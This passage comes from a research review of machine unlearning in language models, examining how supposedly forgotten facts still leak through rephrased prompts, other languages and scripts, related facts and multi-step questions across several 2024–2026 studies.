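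It's also unclear whether the adversarial prompts reach the facts by new routes. One group of prompts added little more than a request to answer "based on your training data", and it succeeded 78 to 83 percent of the time, about as often as most of the other groups. A separate model revised failed prompts and tried again, so some of the success may come from repeated attempts, as with leak@k. The group labelled multiple choice had the lowest or joint-lowest success rate for every method, but it can't be compared directly with Ye and colleagues' multiple-choice test because at least one of its prompts asked for a summary of possible answers without listing any options.

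### Covering the possible questions

Most of these evaluations test a small selection of the questions someone could ask. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUCID, a system for choosing these questions more systematically, and applies it to MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and Harry Potter books.

LUCID turns the forget set and the retain set each into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It removes any fact that appears in both, because a successfully unlearned model should still know it. A language model then writes questions about each remaining fact, using the fact and its source passage. For the news articles, 16,912 of 24,763 facts remained, and these yielded 69,609 questions, about four per fact.

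By comparison, MUSE's 100 questions covered only 0.8 percent of the facts in the news articles and 7.1 percent of those in the books. Removing the shared facts lowered these figures to 0.6 and 1.7 percent.

LUCID found thousands of remembered facts and MUSE found dozens, mainly because LUCID had about 700 times as many questions. Before unlearning, the model reproduced the full reference answer to 33 of MUSE's news questions and 4,688 of LUCID's, only 7 percent of LUCID's total. The change in LUCID's count after unlearning is more useful than the comparison with MUSE. Gradient ascent with a constraint to preserve other knowledge reduced the count to 3,702, while one version of NPO reduced it only to 4,454.

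Before shared facts were removed, the news test had 126,224 questions, and a model unlearned with a method called task vectors still answered 18,166 of them correctly. Removing those facts cut the number of correct answers to 4,853. The model had answered about 24 percent of the discarded questions correctly, compared with 7 percent of the rest. An audit that included the discarded questions would have counted much legitimate knowledge as leakage.

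In a manual check, only 76 percent of the facts automatically extracted from the news articles and 61 percent of those from the books matched the source text. LUCID also removes a shared fact only if the two graphs express it the same way, so some legitimate knowledge probably remains in the test.

LUCID covers facts but doesn't systematically vary how it asks about each one. Four questions written by one model from the same passage may all be ordinary questions with the same name and the same answer. To test for the leaks that a narrow forget set might leave, an audit would need to ask about each fact in a fixed set of forms, such as a paraphrase, a completion, an alias, a reversal and a multiple-choice version. Using these five forms for the 16,912 news facts would take 84,560 questions, only about a fifth more than Jiang and colleagues generated.

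## Leakage through other languages and scripts

Translation offers more ways to elicit a fact than rewording does. The question and the answer can each be in any language the model can use, so ten languages give 100 pairings for a single wording of the question. A translated question also asks for the same fact and, unlike a multiple-choice question, does not include the right answer in the prompt.

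### The Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor

Skow and colleagues built the widest test of this kind, the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor. They translated TOFU and a second benchmark, LUME, into 174 language-script pairs. Of these, 101 are low-resource, meaning little text exists for training models in them.

They taught the facts to three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) in one language at a time. Using 27 languages per model gave 81 fine-tuned versions. They then applied three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO) to each version in the language it was taught in. Because of their 95 percent stopping rule, the methods produced roughly equal forgetting in that language.

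For example, if a model learned and unlearned a fact in English, one test uses a Spanish question and scores the English answer, and another uses Spanish for both question and answer. The table gives the share of the access gained through learning that unlearning removed, averaged over the models.

| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the trained language | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
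| Removed with the question translated | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Removed with question and answer translated | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

RMU appears to remove all access to the facts in the language used for unlearning, but 36.5 percent of the access remains when both question and answer are in another language. The figure for gradient difference is 110.5 percent because it pushes scores below the reference model's, which hides the languages in which the facts are still accessible.

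Forgetting carried over much better when the answer stayed in the language used for unlearning. The scoring may partly explain this. To score an answer, the researchers feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and record the probability it assigns to each next token. If the answer is still in English, those tokens are the same ones that appeared in the forget set, and only the question is new.

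Widely spoken languages sometimes leak the most. Russian leaked the most in 27 of 70 models unlearned with RMU, and English did in 10. With SimNPO, no language leaked the most in more than five models.

### Percentages of a small gain

In many of these languages, the models had little access to the facts even before unlearning. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average in the taught language and by 0.47 when only the question was translated. When both the question and the answer were translated, the gain was 0.09 overall and 0.03 for Llama. Only 54 percent of the languages met Skow and colleagues' threshold for enough access to measure.

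At face value, the 36.5 percent of a 0.09 gain that remained after RMU is a probability of about 0.03. The 2.8 percent that remained after SimNPO in the trained language is about 0.02, because the gain there was much larger. The comparison is rough, since languages that passed the threshold had gained more than the average. Still, the large difference in percentages corresponds to a small difference in probability.

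Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, also found that facts taught to Qwen2.5-7B in English carried over weakly to other languages. The model scored 93 out of 100 on questions in English but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

Teaching a fact in one language also makes unlearning in that language likely to transfer strongly to others, for a reason that has little to do with shared storage. In the linear illustration, teaching through route 1 moves the weights along that route's gradient, and route 2 gains access in proportion to the overlap r. Unlearning through route 1 moves the weights back along the same line, so both routes return to where they started and removal is 100 percent on both, whether r is 0.9 or 0.1.

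The ranking of the methods fits this explanation. Gradient difference, which comes closest to reversing the original training, removed the most in other languages, while RMU, which scrambles internal activations, removed the least. Languages that gained more access during teaching also tended to lose more during unlearning, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 for gradient difference and SimNPO and 0.35 to 0.74 for RMU. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same fine-tuned score.

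### One language in two scripts

People write Hindi in both its native Devanagari script and Latin letters. Skow and colleagues trained models to forget facts using questions in one script, then asked the same questions in the other, with the answers always in Devanagari. Small gains cannot explain the result.

One question asks which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. Unlearning on romanized questions reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for the romanized version, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the native-script version. This question has no reference score from a model that never learned the fact, but even if that score were 0.5, residual access would be (0.955 − 0.5) / (0.984 − 0.5), or 94 percent.

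The model was producing the same answer in the same script, so unfamiliar output tokens cannot be the cause. The difference must start with how the model processes the question. The model may store separate copies of the fact, or one copy that it reaches by a separate path for each script.

The pattern held across 16 runs with two model families. When the test used the same script as unlearning, the answer's log-probability fell by an extra 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. These drops divide the probability by a further factor of about 420 and 3,900, respectively.

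This is hard to reconcile with the removal of more than 90 percent when only the question was translated. One difference is that the Hindi runs all had 100 training steps, with no check for equal forgetting. Another may be the direction, from romanized training to native-script testing. The model started out almost certain of the answer to the native-script question, which suggests that it had learned the fact in that script and that romanized training was not simply undoing the original learning. But removal was also weak when the researchers trained on native script and tested on romanized questions, which the linear picture does not explain.

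Rewording within English had milder effects. After SimNPO, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability for questions with a changed modal verb than for other rewordings in 67.6 percent of comparisons, the highest rate of any type. But that rate was 77.7 percent before unlearning, so these questions were already easier, and there were only 28 of them. Rewordings that change the sentence type, such as "Tell me the full name of…", are more interesting because their rate rose from 53.7 to 58.1 percent.

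### Facts taught in every language

Well-known facts usually appear in a model's training data in many languages, so a more realistic test teaches each fact in several. Skow and colleagues taught nine further models each fact in six languages. Applying SimNPO in just one of the six left, on average, 82 percent of the original access in the other five. In the models taught in a single language, it had left 18 percent in other languages.

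The two experiments used the same stopping rule but different sets of languages and slightly different training settings. The gap is still large, and the percentages for the six-language models are based on facts that the models knew well in every language. In the linear illustration, residual access after training on one route is 1 − r, where r is the overlap, so 82 percent corresponds to an overlap of 0.18.

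Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found similarly uneven forgetting in a larger model, Aya-Expanse 8B. They taught it TOFU in ten languages and then used a forget set about two authors in one language at a time. They also trained a retain-only model, so their published probabilities can be converted into residual access. These are the results of unlearning in English:

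| Language of question and answer | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with drift penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | −10% | −10% | 18% |
| French | 16% | 3% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 23% | 11% | 77% |
| Korean | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Russian | 45% | 33% | 83% |
| Japanese | 56% | 47% | 87% |
| Hebrew | 62% | 51% | 86% |
| Arabic | 65% | 54% | 90% |
| Farsi | 68% | 60% | 94% |
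| Hindi | 82% | 72% | 97% |

The drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original predictions on the retain set. NPO appears to leak most, but it had also forgotten less in English after the same five passes through the data, so the columns do not show how the methods compare at equal forgetting.

In one example, the model learned that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, it named a made-up prize when asked in English but still answered "Prix Goncourt" when asked in French.

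Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that, of the language properties they tested, differences in syntax best predicted transfer, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for differences in sound patterns. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation. Korean is a clear exception, since it shares neither a script nor a language family with English, yet the unlearned facts were less accessible in Korean than in Russian.

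In their experiment on stereotypes, by contrast, training in English made stereotyped answers less common in all ten languages. They trained the model to answer "Unknown" when a multiple-choice question invited a stereotype about a nationality, which taught it a general rule for answering one kind of question. A model can apply such a rule in any language without losing the associations behind the stereotypes, so the result is weak evidence about how forgetting spreads.

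### Forgetting that spreads too far

Forgetting can also reach languages where it should not. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the CLLPU benchmark to test for this in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. It has 72,000 questions in ten languages, covering 800 pairs of facts about events that postdate Llama 3.1. Each pair contains a fact to forget and a similar one to keep. For example, a fact about Hurricane Helene may be paired with one about Hurricane Milton.

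The benchmark sets two goals. In the common-goal setting, a model trained to forget in one language should forget in all ten. In the language-conditioned setting, it should forget only in the language used for training. The second goal is a demanding test of whether forgetting can be confined to one language, and meeting it would not satisfy someone who wanted their data deleted.

In the language-conditioned setting, gradient difference lowered the average ROUGE-L score in other languages from 0.8068 to 0.1788, although the aim was to leave it unchanged. Much of this drop came from general damage to the model, since the score on similar facts it was supposed to keep fell almost as far, from 0.8016 to 0.2787.

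In Shao and colleagues' common-goal setting, all six unlearning methods brought scores in other languages below 0.208, the score of a reference model that never learned the facts. Gradient difference, for example, lowered the score from 0.766 to 0.144, so its average residual access was −12 percent. These results complicate the paper's conclusion that forgetting was incomplete, which it based on scores staying higher in other languages than in the trained one.

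Knowledge still leaked heavily between some pairs of languages. After unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali, the score on English questions was 0.519, well above the reference average, while the same method applied in English left a score of 0.009 on Bengali questions.

The retain set's protection also depends on language. After unlearning with NPO, the score on retained facts was 0.739 in the retain set's language, close to the original 0.763, but 0.391 in the other languages. Some of the apparent transfer of unlearning across languages is therefore damage in languages that the retain set did not protect.

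### Disagreement over direction

Most of these studies find that transfer between two languages can be stronger in one direction than the other, but their results differ on which direction is stronger. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports asymmetric transfer in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23.

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues suggest that unlearning in a language with less training data may affect English more than unlearning in English affects that language. With the drift penalty, 33 percent of access through Russian questions remained after unlearning in English, compared with 11 percent of access through English questions after unlearning in Russian. The CLLPU results for Bengali suggest the opposite, as do those of Xiang and colleagues, who found that unlearning in English lowered the score on facts taught in Turkish by 55 points, while unlearning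 in Turkish lowered the score on facts taught in English by 16.

Unequal training may explain some of this. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues ran every language for the same number of passes, but some runs did more general harm to the model than others. Unlearning in Farsi raised perplexity by an average of 1.44 across the ten languages, compared with 0.55 for English. With plain gradient difference, the asymmetry between English and Russian nearly disappeared. The probability of the forgotten answers fell to 50 percent of its original value in one direction and 46 percent in the other.

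Another possible reason is that languages overlap more in some models than in others. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that forgetting could be asymmetric when the parameters used for two languages are only partly aligned.

### Following one fact across languages

An average forgetting score for each language can hide whether the same facts survive in every language. If a model forgets half of the facts in German and the other half in Russian, the score is 50% in each language, but someone who asks in both can recover every fact. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that track each fact across languages.

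The knowledge separability score begins with a forgetting score for each fact:

S = 1 − average probability of the correct answer across languages

The separability score measures how well S distinguishes facts in the forget set from facts in the retain set. It is an ROC-AUC, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A second version gives more weight to facts in the retain set that the model has forgotten.

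The knowledge persistence score is the share of facts forgotten in one language that the model can still recall in another, averaged over the other languages. If the model has forgotten 100 facts in German but still recalls 15 of them in Russian, persistence from German to Russian is 0.15.

Hwang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, made it unlearn some of them in all eight, and reserved Spanish and Afrikaans for testing. When the forget set was 1 percent of the data, NPO reached a separability score of 0.99 in the eight trained languages but only 0.70 in Spanish and Afrikaans.

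That gap looks like leakage, but it could also appear if the model had never learned many of the facts in Spanish or Afrikaans. Forgotten and retained facts would then have similar scores in those languages regardless of unlearning. The persistence scores give some support to this explanation. The model still answered an average of 15 percent of the facts forgotten in a trained language when asked in the other trained languages, and 10 percent when asked in the two untrained ones.

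With a forget set of 3 percent, persistence among the trained languages rose to 37 percent. The forget set contained every fact in all of those languages, so this reflects incomplete forgetting in the languages used for unlearning. Neither score is corrected for what a retain-only model would get right, so some of the surviving answers may be lucky guesses.

### False news and the language that introduced it

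In an earlier paper, *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) found that the language in which a model learned something can matter more than the number of languages in the forget set. They trained Llama-3-8B on articles about 100 news stories, adding false versions in one of nine languages. They then applied gradient difference to newly written articles that contained the same false claims.

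When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of false answers in any language. When they were in another language, the results depended on the forget set:

| Language of the forget set | Change in false answers |
|---|---|
| English | 90% fewer in English; 55% fewer in the language of the false articles, then no further progress |
| The language of the false articles | 97% fewer in that language and 84% fewer in low-resource languages, but 11% more in English |
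| Twenty other languages | 30% more in English and 117% more in low-resource languages |
| Half English, half the language of the false articles | Nearly all removed in every language tested |

The failure with 20 languages is evidence against the idea that adding routes always helps. Unlearning in the 20 languages did reduce false answers in the three of them that Lu and Koehn checked. But the 20 included neither the language in which the model had learned the claims nor English, which models often used for their answers. The 117 percent increase may also start from a low count. For instance, false claims taught in Hausa appeared in 82 answers to questions in Hausa, but in at most 11 answers to questions in any other language.

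Unlearning in the original language may have worked so well for low-resource questions because of the language the models answered in. When asked in a low-resource language about a false claim, they often replied in the language of the false articles, which forget training had covered. This matches the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, where unlearning transferred strongly when only the question was translated.

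Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues dispute this study's emphasis on how much training data each language has, because transfer in their own experiments did not run mainly through high-resource languages. The difference in experimental design could explain the disagreement. A false claim taught in Hausa can reach other languages only through whatever they share with Hausa inside the model, and languages the model has learned well share more. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues taught every fact directly in all ten languages, so access did not depend on that sharing.

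### Choosing which languages to train

Translating every forget set into every language takes a lot of resources, so Skow and colleagues developed COVER, a method for choosing a few languages such that unlearning in them should spread to the rest. It needs only harmless questions from the retain set and their translations.

COVER runs each question through the model in every language and records the hidden state, meaning the internal activations, at the question's last token. It then compares the states for two languages using cosine similarity, averaged over the layers. For each question, it calculates a margin:

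margin = similarity to its own translation − highest similarity to any other question in that language

If an English question has a similarity of 0.80 to its Spanish translation and 0.65 to the closest other Spanish question, the margin is 0.15. The first similarity isn't enough by itself, because a model may give all Spanish questions similar states regardless of their meaning. A large average margin suggests that the model matches questions in the two languages by meaning.

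An untrained language's coverage is its largest average margin with any of the chosen languages. The simple version of COVER picks the set of languages with the highest average coverage. The full version combines six summaries of the margins, such as the lowest coverage of any untrained language, using weights fitted to the results of 180 earlier choices of languages.

The main test used models taught in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, with three of the six in the forget set. Compared with the average of all 20 possible choices, COVER lowered residual access in the other three languages by 7.8 to 27.3 percent in relative terms. The largest reduction was for Tiny Aya, from 39 to 29 percent. The smallest was for Llama, from 49 to 45 percent, and it varied so much with the order of the training data that it may be noise. In that Llama test, reusing the best three languages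 from an earlier forget set worked better than COVER. On news articles translated by people, the reductions were only 0.9 to 6.1 percent.

Choosing the three languages that worked best individually was sometimes worse than using COVER's choice. In a test with a different set of six languages, the best three for Llama were English, Spanish and Chinese, and the model still produced 32.4 percent of the forgotten answers in full. With COVER's choice of English, Arabic and Japanese, it produced 25.7 percent in full. Languages that work well alone may affect mostly the same other languages, so combining them would add little.

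Putting all six languages in the forget set removed more but did more damage. These are averages over nine models:

| Languages in the forget set | Forgotten answers disclosed in full | Gibberish answers | Fall in probability on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Gibberish was more than five times as common with six languages in the forget set as with English alone, though most of that increase had appeared with three. The damage to retained facts was almost the same for one language and for six. The researchers picked the best three languages after seeing the results, partly for how well they preserved retained facts, so the three-language row is more favourable than a developer choosing in advance could expect. With all six languages in the forget set, the models still gave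 about one in seven forgotten answers in full, on routes that forget training had covered directly.

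## Leakage through related facts and reasoning chains

People can also reach an unlearned fact through other facts. After a model has unlearned "Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry", someone could ask it what job Reid's father does, or ask who Reid's brother is and then who the brother's father is. Researchers often call both cases multi-hop leakage, but a correct answer implies something very different in each about what remains in the model's weights.

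### Retrieval and deduction

Suppose Richard is a banker, and the forget set contains only the question of who Reid Perry's father is. To answer "What job does Reid Perry's father do?", the model has to get from Reid to Richard, the bridge entity, through the link that unlearning should have removed. If it answers "banker" and isn't guessing, it has probably retrieved the target fact. UGBench's one-hop questions, such as the one about the birthday of Prince Charles's son, work the same way.

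Even if unlearning removed the link between Reid and Richard, the model may still be able to deduce it from the facts it retains about Reid's brother Quentin. A retain-only reference model may also be able to deduce it, because it learned the same supporting facts.

Comparison with the reference model therefore distinguishes retrieval from deduction. The reference model can't retrieve a fact it never saw, so retrieval raises only the unlearned model's score. Residual access is then above zero, which is evidence that the target is still stored. Deduction raises both models' scores and leaves residual access near zero, so it isn't evidence of storage.

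One question can involve both deduction and retrieval. The model might deduce through Quentin that Reid's father is Richard, and then recall that Richard is a banker. A model that has often read about Tesla and Pretoria together could also answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" without first identifying Elon Musk. The clearest test of retrieval uses a target that no retained fact implies, such as the number of seconds between a launch and an explosion.

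### Should unlearning prevent deduction?

Under the usual definition, unlearning need not stop a model from giving the forgotten information. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", says that the proper standard is a model trained without the forget data. That model may still give similar answers if the information remains in the other data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) likewise separates removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs, and warns that conflating the two creates confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

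A model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) count a fact as unlearned only if a strong adversary, free to question the model about anything related, can't infer it beyond a chosen threshold. To test this, they ask the unlearned model about related facts, keep the ones it affirms with enough confidence, and give them to a more powerful language model acting as judge. Even facts that the model held with low confidence helped the judge considerably. The test measures what a capable adversary could infer with the model's help, which may be more than the model could infer by itself.

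*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the stricter standard on the practical grounds that users and regulators care whether protected content is accessible, however the question is worded.

Supporting facts are difficult to delete because they usually have other uses. *UnUnlearning* (2024) gives the example of a model that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. Deleting "tiger" leaves "big" and "striped" in place, and deleting those as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

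The right standard for unlearning depends on why someone wants the fact removed. A person who asks a company to delete their data can reasonably expect the model to behave as if it had never seen that data. If the goal is to keep people from getting weapons knowledge, removing it does little good when the model can reconstruct it from related facts. Preventing this may require removing harmless knowledge too, or filtering the model's answers.

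### Superficial, deep and minimal deep unlearning

In the study that introduced the Perry family, Wu and colleagues formalized the stricter standard. Let K be the set of facts a model knows, and U the set that unlearning removes. The deductive closure of the remaining facts, K \ U, contains those facts and everything derivable from them by repeatedly applying a fixed set of rules. Unlearning is deep if the target fact lies outside this closure, and superficial if the target is gone from K \ U but can still be derived from it. A set U that achieves deep unlearning is minimal if no proper subset of it also does.

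Take a family with three known facts:

- T, the target: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- A: Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.
- B: Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.

One rule says that if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. (This ignores stepchildren, but it holds in the invented families.) The possible results are:

| Facts removed | Facts kept | Type of unlearning |
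|---|---|---|
| T | A, B | Superficial, since A and B imply T |
| T, A | B | Minimal deep |
| T, B | A | Minimal deep |
| T, A, B | None | Deep but not minimal |

Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall, the share of a minimal deep set that it removes. They use whichever minimal set gives the highest recall. Removing only T gives a recall of 1/2. If the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, which implies T by itself, every minimal set must include that fact too, and the recall falls to 1/3. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside the chosen minimal set that the model still knows.

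Their dataset has 48 rules, and deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten others. They tested four methods on four models, unlearning 55 target facts one at a time. One method, task vectors, trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

No combination of method and model reached 80 percent on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent removed the target fact with little loss of other facts. But when recall had to be at least 80 percent, the best result was from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which kept only 77 percent of the other facts. The dataset has about 700 facts, so the model lost roughly 160 unrelated facts in properly forgetting one relationship.

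Much of the recall may have come from this general damage. At the same level of recall, the two Llama models kept more than 80 percent of biographical facts after gradient ascent, but only about 60 percent of family relationships outside the minimal set. The test checks each fact with one question, such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" A model that fails this question could still reach the supporting fact by another route, so the true recall may be lower.

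### Severing the supporting facts

Wang and colleagues, who used the example of the Weasley siblings, try to remove the supporting facts deliberately. Their method, published in September 2026, first asks the model about the target's subject and follows each connection toward the object. It also decodes the model's internal activations to find related names that the answers leave out. A second language model then discards chains that don't imply the target. The method arranges the remaining facts in a graph and uses a minimum cut to choose which of them to add to the forget set.

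Suppose the model can deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings through either parent. It is 90 percent confident that Arthur is Ron's father, 80 percent that he is Ginny's, 90 percent that Molly is Ron's mother and 70 percent that she is Ginny's. Breaking both chains requires removing one fact from each. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, so the cut with the lowest total weight removes the two facts about Ginny, with a total of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

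The experiments covered 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels in each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Wang and colleagues compared forget sets containing only the targets, the targets plus the minimum cut (236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma), and the targets plus every supporting fact they had found (616 and 639). A supporting chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, it scores the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. These are the results for gradient ascent:

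| Model | Forget set | Average chain score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

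Gemma's perfect score in the last row comes from a model that has collapsed. Wrong answers count as broken chains, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. Training on the minimum cut avoided this collapse and still did better than training on the targets alone, as it did with all five methods on both models.

Some of that improvement came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, the score for gradient ascent rose from 0.799 to 0.871, more than half the way to the minimum cut's 0.926. Across the five methods, the extra examples account for between a third and three quarters of the gain.

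The score also measures only how far the supporting chains have weakened, not whether the model, or anyone questioning it, can still deduce the target. A cut can break only the chains that the search has found. The average score across methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more chains for the additional targets. The method also forgets too much by the retain-only standard, because a model never trained on the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings could still name Ginny's parents.

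### Forgotten facts inside longer questions

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) began the research on retrieval through multi-step questions with *Breaking Chains*. They trained two models to forget some of the real-world facts in MQuAKE, a dataset built for testing knowledge edits. They then asked the models questions that took two to four steps to answer, and most of these questions depended on one forgotten fact. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first, before and after NPO combined with training on a retain set.

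| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Phi-3.5-Mini before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, about forgotten facts | 99.2 | 66.8 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| Multi-hop, using a forgotten fact | 98.1 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| Multi-hop, using only retained facts | 98.3 | 95.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

Llama still answered two thirds of the direct questions correctly. If each model had missed every multi-hop question whose underlying fact it could no longer recall directly, multi-hop accuracy would have dropped to about 66 percent in Llama and 33 percent in Phi, but it stayed near 90 percent in both. Phi even improved, probably because it had not fully learned this kind of question and the retain set trained it further.

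The result is weaker for the models' written answers. Llama's multi-hop answers contained about 29 percent of the reference wording both before and after unlearning. On questions that used only retained facts, the figure rose from 28 to 34.5 percent, so unlearning may have prevented an improvement in the multi-hop answers. Larger forget sets lowered multi-hop accuracy further, but they also lowered accuracy on questions that unlearning should not have affected, which suggests general damage to the models.

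Shah and colleagues found a more regular pattern in March 2026. Their system queries the original model about a person, then about each thing named in its answers, and so on, to build a graph of the model's knowledge. It uses paths through the graph to write questions that take one, two or three steps to answer. For Stephen King, a direct question might be "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and a two-step question might be "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?"

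One study applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using the famous people in the RWKU benchmark. On average, the unlearned models correctly answered 20.1 percent of one-step questions, 27.0 percent of two-step questions and 33.9 percent of three-step questions. Leakage rose with each added step for every method. The original model was less accurate on three-step questions, so the relative increase is steeper. The unlearned models kept about 20 percent of the original accuracy on one-step questions, 28 percent on two-step questions and 40 percent on three-step questions.

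To explain this, Shah and colleagues decoded the original model's activations layer by layer. On direct questions, the answer mostly appeared in the middle layers. On two-step questions, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and Stephen King in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the usual path for direct questions and leaves the path through later layers intact. This fits the evidence that models need a fact at two depths. However, Shah and colleagues examined the model before unlearning, so they did not observe the later path surviving. A direct association between Jack Torrance and Stephen King would also produce the right answer, without a second copy of the fact that King wrote *The Shining*.

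### Written reasoning

As with Bob's mother's boss, the model doesn't need a second copy of the fact if it writes out its steps. After it writes "The book is *The Shining*", it has to say who wrote *The Shining*, which is the direct question again. If forget training has stopped the model from answering that question, the written chain should fail at that step.

Choi and colleagues built a system called MUNCH to block multi-hop leakage. It splits a question into single-fact subquestions, has the original model answer each one, and checks how uncertain the unlearned model is about those answers. If the unlearned model is too uncertain about any of them, MUNCH refuses to reply. This works as a filter, but the developer has to keep the original model, which still contains the unlearned facts.

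If written steps always led back to the direct route, they should reduce leakage on two-step questions to about the level of direct ones. Shah and colleagues found almost no change when they prompted models to answer step by step: the average was 26.9 percent, compared with 27.0 percent without the prompt. The model may have settled on an answer before writing anything, or the mention of Jack Torrance may still have helped at the second step. The direct and two-step questions were also separate random samples, so part of the original gap may reflect which facts they covered. (Replacing the intermediate name with an alias raised leakage slightly, to 29.4 percent.)

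Written reasoning makes it easier for a model to deduce a forgotten fact, because it can work through the other facts about Quentin one at a time without retrieving the forgotten one. A correct answer after written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model stored a separate copy of the fact.

### Six forms of indirect question

The studies by Choi and Shah might suggest that indirect questions always leak more. An August 2026 benchmark complicates this. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote indirect questions in six logical forms:

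- Chain: which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship in, when the forgotten fact is that he was a citizen of France.
- Rule: what Harry Potter has to do, given that he is a Seeker in the game of Quidditch.
- Modus tollens: reasoning backward from a consequence that didn't occur to a condition that can't have held.
- Alias: asking about the same person under another name.
- Elimination: ruling out one candidate for Minister for Magic and naming the other.
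- Shared property: what the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common.

They score forgetting on each form as

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

so that 100 percent means complete failure to answer, and a negative score means the model became more accurate. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. PALU makes the model less certain at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting teaches it to ignore important words in the forget set.

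| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Modus tollens | Alias | Elimination | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 69.1 | 33.3 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 31.4 | 44.3 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 69.4 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 80.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
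| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

With task vectors, the forgetting score was more than twice as high on chains as on modus tollens, and slightly higher on chains than on direct questions. RMU scored 22.0 on direct questions but 81.3 on elimination. Qian and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across all three models and six methods, an indirect form scored lower than the direct question, and so leaked more, in 62 of 108 comparisons. For chains, the form closest to the questions in the earlier studies, this happened in 10 of 18 comparisons.

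The negative scores show that something besides stored knowledge affects the results. A score of −54.8 means that accuracy on rule questions rose by more than half after attention shifting, so the original model answered at most 65 percent of them correctly. Training a model to forget facts doesn't teach it those facts, but here it may have changed how readily the model answers or how it formats its answers.

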